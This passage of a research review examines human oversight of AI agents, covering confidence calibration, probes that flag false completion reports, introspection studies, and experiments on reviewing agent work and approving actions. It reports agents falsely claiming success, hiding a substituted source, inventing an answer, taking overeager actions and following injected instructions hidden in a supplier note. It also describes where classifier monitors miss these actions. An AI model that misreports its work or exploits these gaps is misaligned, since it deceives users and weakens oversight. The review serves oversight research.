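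Falling confidence during the work wasn't a useful warning either. Opus 4.5's estimates dropped in 97% of tasks, and by slightly more when the work succeeded than when it failed.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence. The share of failed tasks with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the request lowered estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so it improved calibration without making failures easier to spot. For Opus 4.5, estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes. That difference would help an operator spot failures if it held up in a larger test. Newer models may do better.

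Other studies of agents also find overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of asking agents for their confidence, all of which gave figures higher than the actual success rate. It concludes that the figures are useful for ranking cases but not as probabilities. The AUROC scores above suggest that the ranking can be poor too. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, make agents more overconfident. An operator might easily assume instead that an agent's confidence is better founded after it has looked something up.

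Training can make stated confidence more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded it according to the final outcome. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is 35%, the model earns 0.77 on average by stating 35% and 0.47 by stating 90%. The model therefore does best by stating the true chance.

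Training on recorded runs in three simulated environments raised the model's AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. How far the run had gone and how long the output was explain part of that gain. A predictor using only these two factors scored 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained model in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model was near chance.

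When the agent trained on its own live attempts, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Low confidence from such an agent may therefore mean only that the task is hard, while an operator reviewing finished work wants to know whether this attempt went wrong. An action can also succeed and still be unsafe, since deleting the phone column exactly as planned can break the billing system.

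With enough past cases, a note could put the agent's stated confidence beside its record: "The agent stated 90% confidence. Of the last 50 tasks where it stated about 90%, 31 succeeded." The note should not present the agent's figure as a fact about the work, as in "There is a 90% chance that this is correct."

### How a probe turns activations into a label

A model processes text in small pieces called tokens. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Qwen3-14B, for example, has 5,120 activations for each token at each layer. They have no labels from which an operator could learn what they represent.

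A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers collect activations from many examples, label each example by hand or by rule, and fit a weight to each activation, plus a constant, so that the resulting sum separates the labels. For a new case, the probe calculates the sum s and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). If a probe used only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 2 and the score 0.88, so the probe would flag the case at a threshold of 0.5.

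A probe learns whatever distinguishes the examples with one label from those with the other, so the meaning of its flags depends on how the researchers chose and labelled their examples.

### MCAIR: flagging false claims of completion

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag runs that end in a false claim of completion. They call a report "completion-unfaithful" when it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the run does not support that conclusion. For example, if an agent can't open a file and answers from general knowledge, its report is faithful if it discloses this and unfaithful if it presents the answer as coming from the file. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because they cannot establish intention from a run and its report.

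They collected 3,210 runs from three open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. Some tasks were impossible, for example because the file-reading tool was broken or the requested document didn't exist. They labelled 940 of the reports on these tasks as false claims of completion and 839 as honest admissions. In the other 1,431 runs, the agent completed a solvable task. They added runs to even out the groups, so these numbers don't show how often such agents make false claims.

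The probe combines activations from the first step, up to three recent steps and the final step, each taken at the last token of the step's input, just before the model writes its response. The score for a report is therefore available before the model writes the report, and it reflects the model's state at that point rather than the claims in the report.

On tasks the probes had not seen, their AUROC (here, the chance that a false claim scores higher than a faithful report) was 0.91 to 0.93. The best language-model judges, which read the report and some or all of the log, reached about 0.83 to 0.84. Those judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, both much weaker than the model behind FaithDetector, so a current judge might match the probes.

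The mix of tasks made the test easier than it looks. Every false claim came from an impossible task and every success from a solvable one, so a detector that could only tell whether a task was impossible would have scored about 0.82. The probes scored higher, so they also detected some of the difference between false claims and honest admissions. Their published scores imply that they ranked the false claim above the honest admission in roughly three-quarters of such pairs or more.

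False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary work. The probe for Qwen3-14B caught 87.5% of false claims, and 73% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 15% of faithful reports. If only one report in twenty contained a false claim, fewer than a quarter of the probe's flags would be correct.

MCAIR also acts on the scores while the agent works. When a score exceeds 0.5, the harness replaces the agent's next instruction with a request to check whether it obtained the required evidence, whether a tool failed, and whether it used a substitute source. The agent can do this check twice per alert, for up to three alerts, before it returns to the task. If the final report has a high score, the agent must revise it, up to twice, before the user sees it. Xu and colleagues tested this on impossible tasks with three sets of instructions.

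| Model and instructions | False claims without correction | False claims with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |

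The average reduction was 40.6 percentage points. A plain instruction to report limitations, which needs no access to activations, achieved much of that alone. Xu and colleagues did not test the audit requests without the probe, so it is unclear how much the probe contributed. They also left solvable tasks out of this test, so the results don't show whether a false alarm could make an agent disown work it had done properly.

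In two of their cases, an operator who saw only the probe's flags could not have told an honest report from a false one. In both, Qwen3-8B had to download a document that it could not obtain. In the first, the probe's score reached 0.99999 after the agent's first web search, long before it had reported anything. The agent eventually admitted that it had no document and had saved no summary, but the score for this honest report was still 0.77. In the second, the agent used a different document, and after two revisions it still reported success without disclosing the substitution. The score was 0.89.

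The probe can also miss an obvious case. An agent had to find the last ingredient of a puzzle in a presentation that contained only random filler. It invented the answer "Philosopher's Stone", which the probe scored at only 0.0004.

Probes transferred well to instructions absent from their training data, with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher, but less reliably to new kinds of task. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained without PDF-reading tasks still scored 0.90 on them, but one trained without web research tasks scored 0.50 on those, which is no better than chance. Adding four labelled examples for each combination of instructions and outcome raised the web research score to 0.84, and adding eight raised it to 0.86. A company that gives its agent a new kind of work would therefore need labelled runs of that work before it could rely on the flags.

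Each model also needs its own probe, and training one requires access to the model's activations. Companies that use a closed model through its developer's interface usually don't have that access, so they would need the developer to supply the scores.

### Asking a model about its own state

An operator who suspects a false report might ask the agent whether it meant to mislead. The answer is useful only if it depends on the model's internal state, and not just on what such answers usually look like. Researchers have begun to test this by changing the internal state.

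*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and then ask the model about its internal state. Because the researchers know what they added, they can check the answer. The models answered accurately in some circumstances.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the researchers inject the concept during the first part of a conversation and stop before asking about it. The text is identical with and without the injection, so a model that does better than chance must be using its hidden state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred.

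But a state can influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected what it calls a pain state into models. The state changed their behaviour, and researchers could still detect it in the activations at the point where the answer formed. Models could also learn to name it without error. Yet when asked about it in various ways, they reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

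In these experiments, the researchers know the right answer because they created the state. An operator who asks an agent about its intentions has no known answer to check the reply against. Training can also shape such replies. Mythos 5.1 often mentioned this possibility when Anthropic interviewed it about its circumstances.

After a failed download, a note could include the sentence "The probe flagged this report, and the log shows no successful download." If someone asked the agent about the discrepancy, the note could also include its answer, labeled as the agent's. The evidence would not support adding "The agent intended to mislead," because the probe was trained on labels that record mismatches between an agent's report and its run, and a mistake can cause the same mismatch.

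## Experiments on judging finished work from a summary

An accurate note is useful only if it leads the reader to a better decision. Researchers test this by showing people an agent's finished work, along with an account of how the agent did it, and asking whether the result is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three such studies at Microsoft Research, with twelve participants in each. All of them worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most operators.

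The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

### What people missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

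The wrong pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI shows the browser beside the trace, so the participant could have checked the cart.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, so the right answer depended partly on choices the request had left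 open.

Many participants looked at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This check catches an absurd total but not a plausible one based on a guessed price. Others had doubts but did not pursue them. One noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study tested only one interface, so it can't show how many of these errors a better display would have prevented.

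### Flowchart, citation and specification

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries and asked people to judge answers the agent had already produced. The full trace was available beside each summary.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases linked to screenshots. The specification summary left out the order of events and listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. For example, if the user wants the price of a Friday train ticket, the search must cover Friday. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer but was hard to foresee, such as assuming that a family buying museum passes won't bring guests.

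Each participant judged three answers with each design, two of them wrong.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. Each design was also tested on different questions, so the specification's questions may have been easier. With the flowchart, people judged a list of hikes in Yellowstone and a link to files on the dog genome. With the specification, they judged a list of gyms near a museum and an answer that no gym near a certain park met the criteria. They also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary, so some of the extra accuracy may have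 come from the trace.

Participants could answer that a result was right, that it was wrong, or that they had insufficient information to confirm it. The third option is the closest equivalent to deferring in these studies. The researchers had planned to classify results only as correct or incorrect, but they realised during the sessions that "insufficient" was a valid answer to some questions. Before the analysis, the first author decided that it would count as correct on five of the nine questions. These included both of the wrong answers shown with the citation summary, but only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The rule therefore favoured the citation summary most, so it doesn't explain why the specification did best.

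The answer to one of the five questions was right, but a participant who declined to confirm it still scored as accurate. An operator who did the same would have caused an unnecessary delay. The published percentages combine "wrong" and "insufficient" responses, so they can't show how often people deferred or whether deferring was worth the time.

### Requirements, assumptions and linked evidence

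The third study tested a fuller version of the specification on twelve new people. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't settle it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Readers could select a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant passage in the trace or part of a screenshot. The comparison interface had the same trace and screenshots without these aids.

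Each participant judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong, and could use a browser to check. This time they could answer only yes or no, so nobody could defer. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Specification with links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
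| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new interface did not help participants catch any more errors. The entire gain of four percentage points came from participants accepting two correct answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

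Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, g was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. People also caught errors faster (g = −0.65), but that interval, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero.

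A study of twelve people can reveal a very large effect or suggest what to test next, but it can't show that a design makes no difference. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Even if the 24 judgments of wrong answers with each interface were independent, the equal counts would be compatible with a true change of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. The confidence result is a little firmer, but its interval only just excludes zero. That result rests on eleven judgments per interface, which the calculation treats as independent although some came from the same people.

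With the ordinary trace, participants were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. A company could have used that difference by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the difference disappeared, so if this result holds, that check would no longer help catch wrong answers.

The ticks may be part of the reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that false ticks raised confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own reasoning, so readers saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. The study therefore tested a better arrangement of the agent's account but gave readers no independent evidence about the result. In the terms of the migration note, each tick needed a source, such as "requirement met; agent's report only".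 A version that checked requirements against the log might do better, while an automatic version would probably add errors.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a system that gives people evidence closer to the source. It picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and searches in place. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer themselves. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and in 17 of 28 with an ordinary list of steps and links. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. HANSEL also saved about 37 seconds on tasks that people got right, which is a benefit if accuracy stays the same.

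A better display can help people find out what an agent did. In a test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) raised accuracy on questions about this from 80% to 93%. But an operator who knows exactly what an agent did may still not know whether the result is right. In the third Microsoft study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking a multiplication, for example, doesn't show whether the prices are correct.

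These reviews were still useful. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and people accept all the right answers and 11 in 24 of the wrong ones, as they did with the new interface. About 5% of the accepted answers would then be wrong, half the original rate. The benefit is likely to be smaller in everyday use, because half the answers in the experiment were wrong and people miss more errors when errors are rare. The participants also knew that a researcher was watching, and one admitted that they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

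### Code that passes its checks

People can run finished code as well as read about it, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit each task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

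The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement without making the checks fail. In one of these, a function meant to merge overlapping classes in a gym's timetable also merged classes that ran back to back. In the other, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

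Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task. Nine of twelve people fixed the defect in the billing function, but only one of twelve fixed the one in the timetable. A different choice of defects could easily have given a much higher or lower average.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is people's own rating, after each task, of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, running it with their own inputs or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

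Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of effective oversight. They missed the silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. After that round, participants learned how their first three solutions had actually performed, but their confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly fell.

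Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have led them to think they had checked more thoroughly.

Activity was a poor guide too, because most people did check something. The researchers traced how far each check got.

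| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. The largest drop came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, rerunning the example would not necessarily have exposed the defect. A test with a cancelled charge would have been relevant but would still have passed. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect on the screen and misread it.

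People who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting keystrokes or mouse movements would not have identified these reviewers, and gaze and heart rate did not reliably identify them either. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when the defect was fixed and 5.8 when it was missed, but the longer time includes the repair, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of review would have found the missed defects.

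Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. People who often delegate work to agents may learn how to get results from them without learning how to spot bad ones.

An obvious failure may sharpen attention, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failing checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but this is weak evidence because only six people were in that group. The improvement between rounds is better supported. The success rate rose from 28% to 51%, while the share of tasks with some additional checking stayed at about 92%, so people recognised more of the defects without checking more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement,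 since everyone had also become used to the tasks.

### A reasonable process taken as proof of a correct result

In the second Microsoft study, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One said they could imagine working in a similar way. Others pointed to the mere presence of evidence for each criterion. Participants were least accurate on wrong answers with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on process. In the HANSEL study, some people mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and didn't examine whether it had taken them correctly. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the tests and the required check, and assumed the solution was correct when both passed.

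Judging work by whether the process looks reasonable makes sense for a colleague, whose sloppy work often shows in a sloppy process. It works less well for agents because their process usually looks reasonable whether or not the result is right. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then lowers the chance that the answer is wrong only from 50% to 47%, though the reader may feel much surer that it is right.

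Removing the process from the note is not an obvious solution, because knowing it also matters to people. Participants used it to find real errors, such as a missing step for one of the criteria, and some felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the order of events. A process that looks wrong is good evidence of a bad result, but it is a mistake to treat one that looks right as equally good evidence of a correct result.

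Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed this kind of error in a longer task. They gave 20 professionals an agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They told participants in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a substitute for the missing record from some of the other variables, then used the same variables to predict it. The model scored above 90%, but only because it was recovering the agent's formula. Every step looked like ordinary data science, and the high score seemed to confirm the result. Of the 15 participants who presented a trained model, 11 handed in work with this flaw. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Those who trusted the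 agent more were more confident, but their work was no better.

People also seem to be worse at recognising wrong work than right work. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 programmers judged whether assertions, short statements in code about what a function's result must satisfy, were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was only about 0.6. Plain-language explanations did not improve their judgements overall, and poor explanations raised their confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation. In a follow-up with ten developers, people often compared the assertion with the function's description clause by clause. An assertion can match every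 clause and still fail on an unusual input, such as a list with a repeated number.

Developers use similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of such research, reports that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. That shortcut is least reliable when an agent abandons its plan, because its final report then tends to resemble the plan more than the log.

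One remedy is to give readers reasons both to believe the result and to doubt it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using science and mathematics questions that most participants could not solve themselves. Groups of 25 people saw a model's answers either alone or with some form of explanation, and half the answers were wrong.

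| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Seeing the model's reasoning made people more likely to accept right answers but did not help them catch wrong ones. When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers that came with it, and their judgments were right only 56% of the time. Seeing arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points compared with seeing the answer alone. Each group made roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers, so that difference could be due to chance. Exam questions also differ greatly from an agent's work.

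The idea is easy to try in a note, though. For the database migration, the argument against approval would be that equal counts don't show that each customer still has the right number. From this, the developer would know which comparison to run before approving, which they wouldn't learn from a list of sensible steps.

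## Experiments on approving or denying an action before it runs

People reviewing finished work can take several minutes over one answer, but an approval prompt interrupts other work, concerns a single action and may be the fiftieth of the session. In the largest of the experiments on such prompts published in 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

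The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, stopped 937 of them (89%). The published figures are enough to calculate how many commands both stopped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed if their misses had been unrelated to the check's. They caught six, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too.

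Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Before this study, there was little human data on the decline, so Turan had to assume a curve for it and named a study of real reviewers as the obvious next step. Turan's simulated reviewer would still catch half of the dangerous actions at the fiftieth review, but the real testers caught far fewer than half even at the start.

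The decline may have causes besides fatigue. Testers who had seen dozens of harmless prompts could have stopped expecting a dangerous one, as people do when they search images for rare targets. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who approved quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

### How the automated check works

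Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because developers can review them afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

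The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. It then reasons about whatever it flagged before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
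|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

A miss rate of 17% means that about nine of the 52 dangerous actions were missed. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. If the measured rates held, about two in three blocks would be correct if one call in a hundred were dangerous, but about one in six if it were one in a thousand. False blocks do less damage here than in many systems, because the agent receives the block as the call's result and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the decisions again.

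The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It removes the results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

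The poor version of the migration note includes "Safe, data already copied", the kind of text that Anthropic removes. The finding concerns a model, not a human approver, but it is a reason to test whether people also decide better without the agent's justification. However, if the results are left out too and an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

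In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook something in the session for consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, sets a stricter standard for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it leaves out the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. Production migrations are blocked by default, so the developer in the migration example could not authorise one just by asking the agent to tidy up the customer table.

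The classifier also blocks actions that the user has forbidden in conversation. But it finds these prohibitions by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove them, much as it removed standing rules in Chen's experiments. A deny rule in the settings stays in force after compaction.

The check does much worse on unclear requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk was not. The check let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits inside the project skip the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, and agents often used them to achieve the same effect when a command-line tool was unavailable. The classifier evaluated the other 160 actions. It allowed 70.3% of those it should have stopped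 and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that their requests differ from ordinary traffic, so their result does not contradict the 17%. Anthropic has also changed the check since their test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened it and reports that the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

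Another weakness is that the classifier mostly has to infer a command's effects from its text and the conversation. The one small exception is that Claude Code checks for unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. The effects reports by Wu and colleagues extend this idea to shell commands in general. Their comparison may not reflect auto mode's normal performance, because they ran its classifier on GPT-5.6-luna instead of the model Anthropic uses by default.

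### What the tester study leaves open

The testers had little reason to be careful, because nothing of their own was at risk and approving a prompt was the quickest way to get on with the task. A developer whose own customer table was at risk might check prompts more carefully. But people often pay more attention than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than an overeager one that seems to serve the task.

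It is also unclear how many testers could have understood the command. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its article but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the results could depend heavily on which ones it chose.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check wrongly blocked actions in this study, so the comparison covers only one kind of error. As a rough estimate, the testers' sensitivity would be about 0.8 if they denied 3% of harmless prompts, which is how often Claude Code's users reject prompts in general. That is about the same as for the weak note in the earlier calculation, which flagged only one harmful action in five.

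Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results as it made that product the default. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but asks for more independent confirmation. He also notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands. His example of a hard case is a software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the program it downloads steals data. A person who saw only the command would probably miss this too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

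The testers saw only ordinary prompts, so the study is good evidence that people who answer many such prompts catch few dangerous commands, but it can't show how many they would catch with a better note.

### The same facts, organised by consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the approval note. They studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user allowed both the recipient and the sending of a file, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

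Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added the action's exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order.

The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the effect of the pending action. For the invoices, it displayed a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It also highlighted the relevant log entries, which participants could open. The interface did not label the action a violation, so participants still had to compare it with the instructions. Because the last two interfaces contained the same facts, any difference in results between them should come from how those facts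 were arranged.

Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether the decision was right, so a lower score is better.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
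| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| With instructions and log in time order | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Same facts, by consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which reduced unsafe approvals by 27 between the first interface and the third. Reorganising the same facts removed another ten. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the reorganised version lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also lowered legitimate approvals by 1.7 points, an estimate that is just as uncertain. It saved about five seconds per decision, a result that is slightly better established because its interval just excludes zero.

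People's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the reorganised facts. The clearer display in the third Microsoft study made the match worse, but that display repeated the agent's own false claims, whereas the statements in this experiment came from recorded events and were correct.

Some of the drop in unsafe approvals came from people denying more of both safe and unsafe requests. People also got better at telling the two apart. Pooled sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, was about 1.3 for the short description, 1.6 for the log in time order and 1.8 for the version arranged by consequence.

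Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common harm is. Suppose the stakes are those of the migration example and people keep the same error rates. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the average value per request is 0.49 for approving everything, 0.63 with the short description and 0.73 with the version by consequence. If one in a thousand is harmful, the values are 0.95, 0.89 and 0.85, because false blocks now lose more value than they save by preventing harm. In practice, people's criterion would probably shift if harm were that rare.

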